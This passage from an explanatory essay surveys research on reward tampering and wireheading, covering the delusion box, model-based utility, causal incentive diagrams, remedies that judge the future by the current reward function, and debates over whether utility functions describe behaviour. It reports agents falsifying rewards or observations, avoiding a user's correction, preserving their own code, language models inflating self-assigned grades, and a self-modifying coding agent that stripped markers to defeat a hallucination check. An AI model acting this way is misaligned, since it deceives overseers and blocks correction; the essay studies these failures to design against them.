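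Editing the function would still change what the robot does, so the function has been redirected rather than disconnected. If the designers raised the value of a slow arrival to 20, the robot would wait a while and then fake a slow arrival. Researchers call it tampering when an agent interferes with the inputs, beliefs or code behind its score. An older name is wireheading, after experiments in which rats neglected food to stimulate their brains' pleasure centres through an electrode.

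### The delusion box

The best-known model of this failure, from Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), splits an agent's surroundings into an inner environment and a "delusion box". Every observation from the inner environment passes through the box before reaching the agent. At each step the agent outputs an ordinary action and a program, and the box runs that program on the incoming observation. At first the program leaves observations unchanged. The agent does not initially know that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to become as confident of the box's existence as their arguments require.

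The paper compares four agents that learn and choose in the same way and differ only in their utility functions and in how they weigh future utility.

| Agent | What its utility function favours | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A high reward in the latest observation | Sets the reward to 1 and leaves the rest of the observation alone |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show the goal reached, the sooner the better | Produces the shortest series of observations that counts as success |
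| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Replaces its observations with a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Avoids constant use |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, let *P* be the probability it assigns to the box's existence, and let *r̄* be the average reward it expects without the box. Using the box is worth at least *P* per step. Rewards cannot exceed 1, so not using it is worth at most *Pr̄* + (1 - *P*). The agent therefore starts to use the box no later than when

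$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}$$

The agent needs to be about 71 per cent sure that the box exists if honest work yields 0.6, and about 95 per cent sure if honest work yields 0.95. Increasing this value therefore only delays the switch, since further exploration can bring *P* arbitrarily close to 1.

The goal-seeking agent needs far less confidence, because its utility halves with every step of delay. If the real goal takes ten steps and three fake observations would count as success, the box is the better choice once *P* exceeds 2<sup>3-10</sup>, or 1 in 128.

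The knowledge-seeking agent doesn't use the box constantly because the box would hide what it wants to learn. Doctored observations can at most confirm that the agent is in one of the many possible environments that contain a box. To find out which one, it has to look at the inner environment. Ring and Orseau make this argument for an agent that already has full knowledge of its environment, and they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. They give arguments rather than full proofs for all four results. The exception is of little use to most designers, who want agents to do tasks other than learning.

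A deluded agent may still be dangerous, even though it has everything it wants. The reinforcement-learning agent falsifies only its reward, so it can still see the world, reason about it and act on it. Ring and Orseau also consider a simplified case in which the environment can replace the agent's program with a dummy that always takes the same action and receives no reward. The best reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code. The goal-seeking agent has to blind itself to use the box, so it may first look for a safe place, which Ring and Orseau suggest it could get by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

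### Utility computed from a model of the world

Hibbard's paper proving that his agent never replaces itself was mainly a response to the delusion box. He began with his own dogs, which were out of sight as he wrote. He believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he judged their happiness by that belief, not by what he could see. Watching a film on television would fill his view with false scenes but would not change his belief about the dogs. He proposed that an agent should likewise compute utility in two steps, first inferring a model of the world from its history and then scoring the states the model describes.

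Let *h* be the agent's history of actions and observations, *q* the model it has learned, and *z* a possible sequence of hidden states of the world. The utility of the history is then

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

The history *h* has to include the agent's actions. If the bridge robot sets its own location sensor to "far bank", that action is in *h*, so an accurate model gives the reading no weight and still places the load in the depot.

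Hibbard gives two small examples. In the simpler one, a hidden switch keeps its value for four steps at a time and then takes a random value. The agent scores 1 whenever its action matches the switch's next value, and it can overwrite its only sensor. An agent that watches the switch is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the fourth, so it averages 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. If it keeps the sensor overwritten, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5, so it leaves the sensor alone. In the other, the utility function refers to a variable that the agent never observes and has to infer from two others. Here too, the agent does better with accurate observations.

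In both examples, the agent keeps needing information because chance keeps changing the hidden state. Hibbard acknowledges that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing by continuing to observe, and that his examples don't prove the result for any broad class of agents.

Another difficulty is that designers must write the utility function before the agent has learned the model that the function will read. Hibbard proposes writing a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", and having the agent find the part of its learned model that fits. If nothing fits, the agent fails or keeps searching. If the wrong part fits, the agent still consults the intact function, but the function refers to the wrong thing, even though the agent has not tampered with anything.

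The obvious objection is that the utility function now reads the model, so an agent that wants a high score could corrupt the model.

### Six points of attack

*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) lists the places where an agent could interfere. The agent in the paper observes the world, forms beliefs from its observations, and receives a reward based on what it observes or believes. It can attack a single value, such as one observation, or the procedure that produces such values.

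| Target | What a cleaning robot could do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Overwrite the stored reward with the highest possible number | Simulation |
| Reward function | Rewrite it so that every state of the room earns the maximum | Simulation |
| Observation signal | Feed itself pictures of a clean room | Simulation |
| Observation function | Change its image processing so that every scene looks clean | Simulation |
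| Belief | Edit its memory to record that the room is clean | Causal diagram |
| Belief-update procedure | Treat every observation as evidence that the room is clean | Causal diagram |

What the reward function reads determines which of these attacks would increase the robot's reward. If the function read the true state of the room, the robot would gain nothing by falsifying its observations. In practice, a reward function has to rely on observations of some kind, which gives the robot a reason to falsify them. If the function reads the robot's beliefs instead, the robot no longer gains by closing its eyes, because not seeing dirt doesn't make it believe that the dirt has gone. It might still gain by editing that belief.

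Majha and colleagues leave open whether a robot that updated its beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule would still corrupt them. The rule doesn't allow wishful thinking, but they point out that the resulting belief is still stored somewhere in memory, where a sophisticated robot could find it and change it.

Majha and colleagues tested the first four routes in AIXIjs, a simulator that runs in a web browser and includes a simplified version of the theoretical agent AIXI. The agent moves around a square grid 7 to 20 tiles wide. It receives a small penalty for moving and a large one for hitting a wall, and each time it steps onto a dispenser, it has a fixed probability of receiving a high reward. It knows the layout except for the dispenser's position. Each grid also contains a blue tile that carries out one of the attacks when the agent steps on it. The simulation of the reward-signal attack already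 existed, and its tile sets every later reward to about 10<sup>16</sup>. Majha and colleagues added one tile that makes the reward function return the maximum everywhere, one that makes the agent's observations show it surrounded by gold, and one that changes the observation function so that every location appears to contain gold.

Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently went to the blue tile, while those with less computing power sometimes missed the opportunity. Majha and colleagues don't give success rates. The simulations also make tampering easy, since a single step onto the tile completes the attack. They therefore show that a capable planner will tamper when the designers supply the opportunity, but they don't test whether an agent could devise the attack itself.

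Majha and colleagues call an agent vulnerable if access to its own internal parts leads it to behave differently from an agent without that access. They admit that this definition could include desirable behaviour, such as a robot improving its image processing so that it sees more accurately.

### What a causal diagram can show

An arrow from a robot's action to its beliefs means that the robot may be able to change them, but it does not necessarily have a reason to. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) sets out when such a reason can exist. It defines an agent as having an instrumental goal to cause an event if the agent can cause the event and the event would increase its reward.

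Everitt and colleagues draw diagrams of the agent's actions, its rewards and the things that connect them, with arrows for causal influence. If no path of arrows leads from an action through some event to a reward, the agent cannot have an instrumental goal to cause that event, however capable it becomes. If there is such a path, the agent may have that goal, but it may not, because a mechanism can ignore its inputs, or the reward function may already give every state the maximum reward, so that the agent would gain nothing by changing it. Everitt and colleagues therefore use the diagrams only to rule out incentives. By the same standard, Majha and colleagues' diagrams do not rule out the two belief routes, but they do not establish that an agent would take them either.

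When an object can affect the reward only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to change the object is to make it more informative. For example, if the bridge robot's map affects the reward only by helping the robot choose a route, the robot has a reason to correct the map but none to falsify it.

Everitt and colleagues' main example is a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but they mistakenly gave the agent a reward function that rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for rocks or for diamonds between -1 and +1. An agent that maximises the reward it will actually receive sets both values to +1 and then collects everything.

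### Judging the future by the current reward function

To remove that incentive, the agent can evaluate its plans with the reward function it has now. Let *S*<sub>t</sub> be the state of the world at time *t*, and *R*<sub>t</sub> the reward function in force at that time. At time *k*, the ordinary agent maximises the first of these sums and the modified agent the second:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R_t(S_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R_k(S_t)$$

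The modified agent gains nothing from a future utility function that rewards every outcome, because it does not use that function to evaluate future outcomes. Everitt and colleagues trace this remedy to Schmidhuber's work on the Gödel machine.

The agent still has to predict how it will act if its reward function changes. One version expects the change to alter its later actions, as the realistic agents described earlier do. It foresees that a corrected function would make it gather diamonds, which its current function penalises, so it avoids the user and keeps pushing rocks. The other version plans as if its current function would control all its later actions. It has no reason to avoid the user or visit the tiles, so it walks past the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

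This second version makes nearly the same mistake as the ignorant agents described earlier, but here the mistake lets people correct the agent. Everitt and colleagues leave designers to decide whether the agent should prioritise accepting corrections or protecting its reward function from accidents.

These results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if other agents can read the function, since the agent might then change it to win their trust. The function must also score states of the world rather than its own future contents. For the version that foresees changes, the function must also carry no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might alter it just to learn something from the user's reaction.

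Another remedy is to have the agent treat the user's corrections as evidence about a fixed but unknown reward function. The agent cannot tamper with that function, because it is not stored anywhere in the system. The agent has an incentive to keep the evidence informative, but this could lead it to interrogate the user by force. The designers must also specify in advance how the user's behaviour reflects what the user wants, and the agent has no data to check that specification because it never observes the intended rewards.

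### False inputs under a protected function

An agent that judges the future by its current reward function can still corrupt that function's input. In a second version of the grid, the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the agent's latest view of the goal area, and the agent can add fake diamonds to its view. Everitt and colleagues compare these to little pictures taped over part of a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. Its current reward function gives this plan a high score in advance, because the score depends on the view, which will be full of diamonds.

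Giving an agent and its reward function separate sensors may strengthen the agent's incentive to tamper. If both rely on the same camera, the agent has some reason to keep the picture accurate, because covering the camera would also blind the agent. With separate cameras, it can cover the reward function's camera and still see where it is going.

In principle, a reward function that read the agent's whole history could solve the problem by giving reward only if the agent took exactly the right steps and never touched its camera. But anyone who could write down those steps could program the agent to take them directly.

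Everitt and colleagues' more practical proposal combines Hibbard's idea with their own. The reward function reads the agent's beliefs, and the agent plans with both its current reward function and its current predictive model. They show that this design can create a new problem even without tampering. Suppose an agent stores its belief about a door as two numbers, so that (0.9, 0.1) means a 90 per cent chance that the door is open. After further training, the model might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still read the numbers in the old order would now reward the opposite behaviour, although neither the function nor the world had changed.

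An agent that foresees this has a reason to preserve its predictive model, or to update the reward function whenever the model changes. An agent that plans as if it will keep its present model has no reason to influence future models, provided that the reward function stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. Neither design guarantees that the agent does the intended task, because the reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly and the observations must sometimes show whether the task is done. Everitt and colleagues present these designs as principles and leave most of the practical testing to later work.

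### Why tamper with the score and not with the forecast

People who discuss tampering online have asked why an agent would alter its utility function rather than the part that computes expectations. If the bridge robot wants a large number, it could change its forecast for the road from 4 to 1,000. That looks easier than falsifying a sensor and then preventing anyone from repairing it.

A robot that values outcomes has no reason to make either edit, because its present forecasts show that neither one moves the load.

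A robot that values high future numbers in its reward register has a reason to alter its reward function but not its forecast. Its present forecasting procedure predicts that rewriting the reward function will put 10 in the register. It also predicts that if the robot rewrites the forecast instead, it will take the road and the register will show 4, as before. The robot also needs accurate forecasts after it has tampered, so that it can anticipate anyone who might restore the old function.

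A program designed to keep its own forecast of utility as high as possible would do best to overwrite the register that stores the forecast with a large number. It could then lose its ability to tell good plans from bad ones, including plans to protect itself.

The same distinction helps answer the objection to Hibbard's remedy, which is that an agent could edit the beliefs its utility function reads. Suppose the reward function reads the robot's belief about where the load is. If the robot values high readings, it has a reason to edit that belief to raise its future rewards. If it instead judges the future with its present model, it predicts that after the edit the load will still be in the depot and its belief will be false, so it gives that future a low score. A belief-based utility function therefore protects against tampering only if the agent evaluates the tampering with the beliefs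 it has before the edit.

An agent that does not know it is part of the world it acts on might also alter itself by accident. It may notice that its reward is high whenever a certain number in a running program is high. It could then change that number without recognising the program as its own.

### Language models that grade themselves

Developers increasingly use language models to evaluate their own output, and sometimes train the models on the results. This can give a model direct control over its reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) prove when manipulating the reward should earn an agent more than honest work. They assume that the agent can always take a manipulating action that produces the maximum reward of 1, and that honest actions earn at most *r*, which is less than 1. If *γ* is the discount on later rewards, manipulating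 at every step is worth 1/(1 - *γ*). One honest action followed by the best possible future is worth at most *r* + *γ*/(1 - *γ*). The difference is at least 1 - *r*, whatever the discount. For example, if honest answers earn at most 0.2, the agent loses at least 0.8 each time it gives one.

They then trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. An automatic measure called ROUGE scored the summaries by their overlap with reference summaries. Each training run had 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

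The experiment had three conditions. In the control condition, the reward was an external score and the models did not grade themselves. In the "honest" condition, the models also graded their own answers, but the grades did not affect the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the grade was the reward. The honest and selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so a difference between them comes from the models' control over the reward rather than from the act of grading.

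When Llama controlled its reward on the summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when the reward did not depend on the grade. For film reviews, it was about 0.20 when the grade was the reward. When the reward did not depend on the grade, inflation on reviews and arithmetic was close to zero or negative. Mistral still did the arithmetic task while it inflated its grades, answering about 75 per cent of the problems correctly.

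The 0.55 figure suggests that the models overrated their summaries even when their grades did not affect their reward. Part of that gap may come from ROUGE, which can give a low score to a good summary that uses different words from the reference. But this cannot explain the whole effect, because the extra inflation of about 0.37 appeared only when grades controlled the reward. Llama's accuracy was also much lower in that condition than in the control.

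Africa and Ting say that their models are small, their tasks few and their form of tampering simple. They add that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, for instance to influence whether people deploy it. Their proof concerns an agent that chooses actions for the reward they bring, but in their experiment a training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the model. The results show that training on self-assigned grades produces models that give themselves high grades, but not that these models represent a high grade as a goal.

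### A coding agent that defeated a check

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that repeatedly rewrites itself to become better at programming. The program is named after the Gödel machine, but it tests its changes on coding problems instead of proving that they help. Unlike the models in the self-grading study, which could choose their reward directly, this program had to change its own code to get past its evaluator.

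Each agent in the system is Python code around a language model that never changes. A selected agent reads its own test logs, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The system then tests the new version on coding problems. If the new version works and can still edit code, it joins an archive from which the system picks the next agents to modify. Agents with high scores and few descendants are most likely to be picked. The agents cannot change the archive or the selection procedure.

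After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems on the SWE-bench benchmark, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. In a separate run on another benchmark, Polyglot, the share rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. These gains seem to reflect real skill, because the agent developed on SWE-bench also solved 28.9 per cent of the Polyglot problems, although the system had never tested it on them. An agent that had only learned to fool one benchmark's scoring would be unlikely to improve on another.

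Zhang and colleagues also used the system to look for ways to reduce hallucination, in this case a model's false claims to have used a tool. They report that one of the resulting agents defeated the check for such claims by removing the markers the check used to detect them. The agent altered the record that the scoring code read but left the code in place, so comparing the code with a saved copy would have shown no change.

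The language model did not have to value a high score to write this edit. The system favours high-scoring agents when it chooses which ones to modify, so an agent whose edit deceives the evaluator is more likely to be chosen and to pass the edit on. The pressure towards high scores also came from outside the model in the self-grading study. Zhang and colleagues report no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents, and an edit can defeat a check without malice.

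The researchers ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and recorded every modification so that people could trace a suspicious score to the edit that produced it. They also suggest giving such systems a part that the agents cannot modify and that could evaluate and stop the rest. But the hallucination check failed even though its scoring code was unchanged, so a protected evaluator would also need a record of the agent's behaviour that the agent could not alter.

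## The case that a utility function describes behaviour and is not a part that causes it

Every failure described so far began with a robot that had a utility function in its code, which something then disconnected or redirected. Some decision theorists and AI researchers would question that starting point. In the mathematics that justified the use of utility functions, the function summarises an agent's choices. The agent doesn't have to store it anywhere, and labelling a block of code "utility" doesn't make that code control what the agent does.

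### What the theorem proves

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) sets out a version with four axioms about preferences between prospects, where a prospect assigns a probability to each possible outcome. Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two prospects or to be indifferent between them. Transitivity requires an agent that prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Continuity requires the same agent to give up B for a gamble between A and C if the chance of A is high enough, and to keep B if it is low enough. Independence requires the agent's preference between A and B to stay the same when each is mixed with the same chance of a third prospect.

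"Preference" here means only a disposition to choose. Bales distinguishes the claim that a system calculates expected utilities from the claim that it acts as if it did. The theorem supports only the second claim, which is enough for predicting the system.

An observer can work out utilities for the bridge robot from its behaviour, without ever opening it. The two ends of the scale are arbitrary, so the observer can assign 10 to a fast crossing and -90 to a fall. The observer then watches the robot at bridges with different known risks and finds that it switches to the road when the chance of a broken bridge reaches 6 per cent. At that point the fast route is worth 0.94 × 10 - 0.06 × 90 = 4, so the observer records where the robot switches by giving the road a value of 4 as well.

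Now suppose a second robot's only rule is to drive fast if the chance of a broken bridge is below 6 per cent, and otherwise take the road. It makes the same choices as the first robot, so the same utility function describes it, although its program contains no utilities. The description is useful because it is short. Listing an agent's choice from every pair of a hundred outcomes would take 4,950 entries, but a hundred numbers capture all those choices, along with its choices between gambles.

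Arbital accepts this limit in its argument for expected utility. Its example is Robert, a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If he succeeds, his spending will look as if he puts a consistent price on a life. But suppose he takes every option that costs less than $500,000 per life, rejects every option above $600,000, and is never offered one in between. Prices of $510,000 and $590,000 then fit his choices equally well, and he may never have thought of either.

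Even a program that starts with explicit utilities may stop using them. A participant in an online discussion gave the example of a chess program that assigns 1 to a win, 0 to a draw and -1 to a loss, but can search only ten moves ahead. No game ends that soon, so the program derives a strategy of gaining material, and from then on it calculates only material. Swapping the values of a win and a loss would not change its next move unless it derived its strategy again.

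### A robot that shoots at blue

Anyone watching the robot in the blogger Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) would wrongly conclude that it wants to rid the world of blue objects. The robot moves forward, sweeps a camera around and averages the colour of the pixels. If the blue component passes a threshold, it fires a laser at that part of the scene and then moves on.

Alexander then puts the robot in a room where a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object. Destroying the projector would remove the blue, but the robot ignores it and fires through the hologram every time it enters. If someone fits a lens that makes yellow things look blue, the robot doesn't resist, and afterwards it shoots yellow things. The robot could still be described as minimising whatever its present visual system registers as blue, except for holograms, but Alexander compares this to overfitting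 a curve. He calls the robot "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". The goal belonged to whoever built it, perhaps a government department whose enemies wore blue uniforms.

He also imagines giving the robot human-level intelligence in a side module that cannot read the robot's source code. The module watches the robot, concludes that its mission is to eliminate blue things, and is horrified when it starts shooting yellow ones. The module's goal is a disconnected function, because the laser would fire at the same targets even if the module came to love blue.

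In the comments, Wei Dai proposed a twin that does have a utility function. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, gives negative utility to blue cells, and always predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour. It behaves just like the original unless someone corrects that prediction. Once the twin predicts that its shots will pass through holograms, it gains no utility by firing at them. The original has no prediction to correct, so it keeps firing.

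The two robots also differ in whether they could protect a goal. A robot that aimed to kill terrorists and could foresee the effect of a hacker's edit would try to stop the hacker from turning it into a car-making robot. Alexander's robot would react to the hacker only if he wore blue. Omohundro's argument that agents guard their goals therefore applies only to machines that compare futures, not to every machine that can be described as having a goal.

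### A function for every policy

A utility function exists for any behaviour whatever. Everitt and colleagues give the construction in their paper on self-modification. Take any policy *π*, and let *h* be the history before the agent's latest action *a*. Then define

$$u^{\pi}(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(h) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An agent that follows *π* scores the maximum of 1 at every step, so *π* is optimal for this function. This makes "this system maximises a utility function" an empty claim. The robot with the table entry "always fast" maximises a function that gives 1 for driving fast, and a rock maximises one that gives 1 for lying still.

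The claim that a robot maximises expected utility can be false if we restrict what the utility function may score. Suppose the function may score only how a trip ends, and the robot drives fast when the chance of a broken bridge is 2 per cent, takes the road at 10 per cent, and drives fast again at 50 per cent. No utilities for the endings fit this pattern, because the difference between the two routes' expected utilities changes linearly with that probability and so can change sign only once. A function that rewards the robot for following its own policy still fits, because it scores the choice of route itself. A theorem about choices doesn't determine which kind of function an observer should use.

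### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observation alone is not enough to avoid this construction. The paper concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want by watching them act. Most such methods assume that people choose the best action, perhaps with random errors. But people make systematic mistakes, so the machine has to work out both what they want and how well they pursue it.

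They represent an agent as a pair (*p*, *R*). The reward function *R* scores actions in each state and serves as the agent's utility function. The planner *p* turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all the agent's rationality and biases. They also assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every state, so further observation would add no information.

Their first theorem is that for every policy and every *R*, some planner turns *R* into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore *R* and always output the policy. Complete knowledge of behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. A second ambiguity arises even if the planner does use *R*. Let -*p* be the planner that does with any reward function what *p* would do with its negative. Then

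$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

An agent that maximises *R* and an agent that minimises -*R* act in the same way. Four versions of the bridge robot show both ambiguities when the chance of a broken bridge is 0.1.

| Robot | Fast, sound | Fast, broken | Careful | Expected value of fast | Expected value of careful | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | -90 | 4 | 0 | 4 | Highest value |
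| Negated | -10 | 90 | -4 | 0 | -4 | Lowest value |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Copies the original's route |
| Obedient | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Highest value |

All four take the road. If the chance of a broken bridge were 0.02, the original would take the fast route instead. The obedient robot would do the same, because its function gives 1 to whichever route the original would choose. The negated robot would compare -8 with -4 and pick the lower number, which is also the fast route. Testing which route they choose therefore cannot tell the four apart.

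An inspector who opened the negated robot and found 90 next to "fast, broken" might think that it wanted to fall into the river. If the inspector corrected the numbers but left the decision rule alone, they would produce the robot with "min" for "max", which drives onto the bridge. The stored function does affect the route, but in the opposite direction to what its label suggests.

Reading a program's code helps only if the reader can tell what its parts mean. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the other two tens, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and expect to win because of the cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because of his confidence. In the first case, her program could estimate her chance of winning from the cards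 and call if it is above a half. In the second, it could estimate that chance from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below a half. Reading the program would reveal her aim, provided that variables with names like "cards" and "behaviour" stand for what their names suggest, but a brain has no such names to read.

The ambiguity does little harm while a planner and its reward function stay together. Engineers often write programs that minimise a cost, and many would read the negated robot's numbers as costs. The ambiguity becomes dangerous when someone extracts the function and gives it to a different planner, as inverse reinforcement learning sets out to do. For example, a powerful machine that maximised the negated robot's numbers would push robots off bridges.

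Armstrong and Mindermann also give a lower bound on the worst-case damage. Regret is the gap between the best result any policy could achieve under a reward function and the result the chosen policy achieves. Whatever policy a helper adopts, its regret under some reward function is at least half the greatest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. The helper can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function is compatible with the person's behaviour.

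### Whether simplicity settles it

Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity does not favour the right pair. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object.

Suppose someone has found the simplest pair that fits a person's policy *π*. A short addition to its program runs the planner on the reward function and so produces *π*. Another short addition wraps *π* in a planner *p*<sub>π</sub> that ignores its input, and pairs it with a reward function that is zero everywhere. If the additions take at most *c* bits,

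$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c$$

The empty and obedient pairs are therefore both almost as simple as the simplest possible pair. Turning (*p*, *R*) into (-*p*, -*R*) takes only two minus signs, so complexity hardly distinguishes what a person wants from its exact opposite. The result depends on the programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the correct pair was a single symbol. The result mostly holds when complexity includes running time as well as length.

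They conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than these. It has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. Cultures and individuals also differ over which behaviour counts as rational, and some people change their minds when pressed. Someone who knew exactly what a person does would still have to make all these judgements.

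One critic replied that the reasonable pair may be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the policy, if people really do act by planning towards goals. The empty and obedient pairs would then be slightly longer, because they contain the reasonable pair, so a search for the shortest program would find the reasonable pair first. The critic also argued that the same reasoning would undermine the use of simplicity in physics, which most physicists still trust. One could describe the whole history of the universe with an empty starting state and a law that this exact history follows.

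Armstrong answered that a bit or two of extra information could rule out the known bad pairs, but others nearly as bad would replace them. He also thought that human behaviour does not divide naturally into preferences and rationality the way physics divides into laws and starting conditions. Another participant pointed out that predicting people does not require this division, so the shortest program that predicts them may contain neither a planner nor a reward function.

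The critic seems right that the conjecture, which its authors call informal, remains unproven. Their argument about the opposite pair is harder to answer. Even if the reasonable pair were the shortest, it would be only a few bits shorter than its opposite, and in a language built around minimisation the opposite might be shorter. The choice between what people want and the reverse shouldn't depend on which operation is shorter to write in a particular language.

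People attribute preferences to one another and often agree on what those preferences are. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions, their term for assumptions not learned from observation alone. In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong compares this habit of attributing preferences with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means treating something as a rational agent in order to predict its behaviour. Armstrong's stance is instead meant to find out what people prefer so that someone can satisfy those preferences.

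### The argument from coherence

The opposing case holds that capable agents will have utility functions in more than this weak sense. Arbital gives the example of Alice, who begins with eight apples and one orange. She trades all the apples for two oranges, then sells one orange for two apples and another for three. She ends with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than she started with. No consistent exchange rate explains her trades, because she paid four apples for each orange and sold two oranges for less. Arbital argues that an agent that avoids all such losses must act as if it assigned consistent utilities. A powerful AI would notice any waste that people could notice, so it would look coherent to them.

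Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence, together with an agent's own preferences and beliefs, constrains the agent's behaviour. She concludes that this puts pressure on the agent to become more goal-directed, meaning that it consistently makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) is the best-known reply. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, reduces it to the premises that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. So maximising some utility function does not show that a system is goal-directed. Fernandez accepts the argument as technically sound but thinks it overlooks an important connection between coherence and goals.

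The reply applies even to Alice. If her utility function covers whole histories, it can give its highest value to the history in which she makes exactly those three trades. In that case, she has lost nothing she wanted. An observer who calls her trades wasteful must assume that she cares only about the fruit she ends up with.

Defenders answer that nobody is likely to build an agent that goes round in circles because it likes doing so, since training usually grades an AI by results and would weed it out. This is a good reason to expect capable systems to care about outcomes, but it comes from how AIs are trained, not from the theorem. An AI that could predict everything perfectly would have no use for probabilities. The theorem would then require little more of it than a consistent ranking of outcomes, and any danger would have to come from which outcomes it ranked highly.

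Bales finds an earlier gap in the argument that unexploitable agents act as if they maximised expected utility. The argument requires that breaking any of the four axioms exposes an agent to a guaranteed loss, but he finds no argument that this holds for continuity. Suppose a bridge robot prefers a fast crossing to the road, but will take the road rather than accept any risk of a fall, however small. Its choices don't fit any utility function that scores only how the trip ends. If a fall were worth minus a million, an expected-utility maximiser would still drive fast whenever the risk was below about 6 in a million, but this robot would take the road.

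A trader could charge this robot a penny to remove a 10 per cent risk of a fall, and the same penny to remove a risk of one in a billion. The robot gets extra safety for its penny, so its loss is not guaranteed, though paying may look foolish. According to Bales, Gustafsson's money pump for continuity is weaker in this way, and he doubts that advanced AI would necessarily avoid such payments. The argument for completeness is also disputed, though Bales suspects that it succeeds.

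Even if the argument were repaired, its conclusion would be that an AI acts as if it maximised expected utility, which leaves open how the AI works inside. Bales treats as a further premise the claim that knowing this conclusion would help anyone predict what the AI will do. He suggests that finding out what goals, if any, an AI is likely to develop may sometimes matter more than modelling its decision procedure.

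### What there is to preserve

If a utility function is only a description of behaviour, then preserving it means preserving a pattern of behaviour. The bridge robot could replace its utilities with the rule "fast below 6 per cent" and keep the same utility function, as long as the rule led to the same choices. If it kept the file but changed "max" to "min", it would lose that function. A utility function in this sense cannot be disconnected from behaviour, because whatever the agent does determines the function, but a piece of code can be wrongly labelled as the agent's utility function.

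The guarantee for realistic agents already concerns behaviour, since it protects the value of what the agent does and allows the agent to replace the calculation behind it. But the same behaviour can be described in more than one way. After someone fits the lens to Alexander's robot, the robot still fires when its camera registers blue, but it no longer fires at blue things. Whether its utility function has been preserved depends on which of these patterns the observer used to describe the robot's behaviour.

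A robot's internal parts still matter when its situation changes. Until now, one utility function has described both bridge robots perfectly. Suppose they start carrying urgent medicine, and an engineer raises the stored value of a fast, safe crossing from 10 to 20. The robot that calculates expected utilities will now drive fast whenever the chance of a broken bridge is below about 14.5 per cent. The robot with the single rule will still drive fast only when that chance is below 6 per cent, even if the engineer gives it a copy of the new utilities.

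## Whether goal protection survives reasoning errors and successors that cannot be fully checked

The proof that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself applies only if the agent's first policy is perfect. An agent with small flaws would still keep most of this protection if those flaws led only to slightly harmful changes. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that this is true of some flaws but not others.

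They use the policy-modification model of Everitt and colleagues, in which a future is worth at most 1/(1 - *γ*), where *γ* is the discount factor for later utility.

### Four small imperfections

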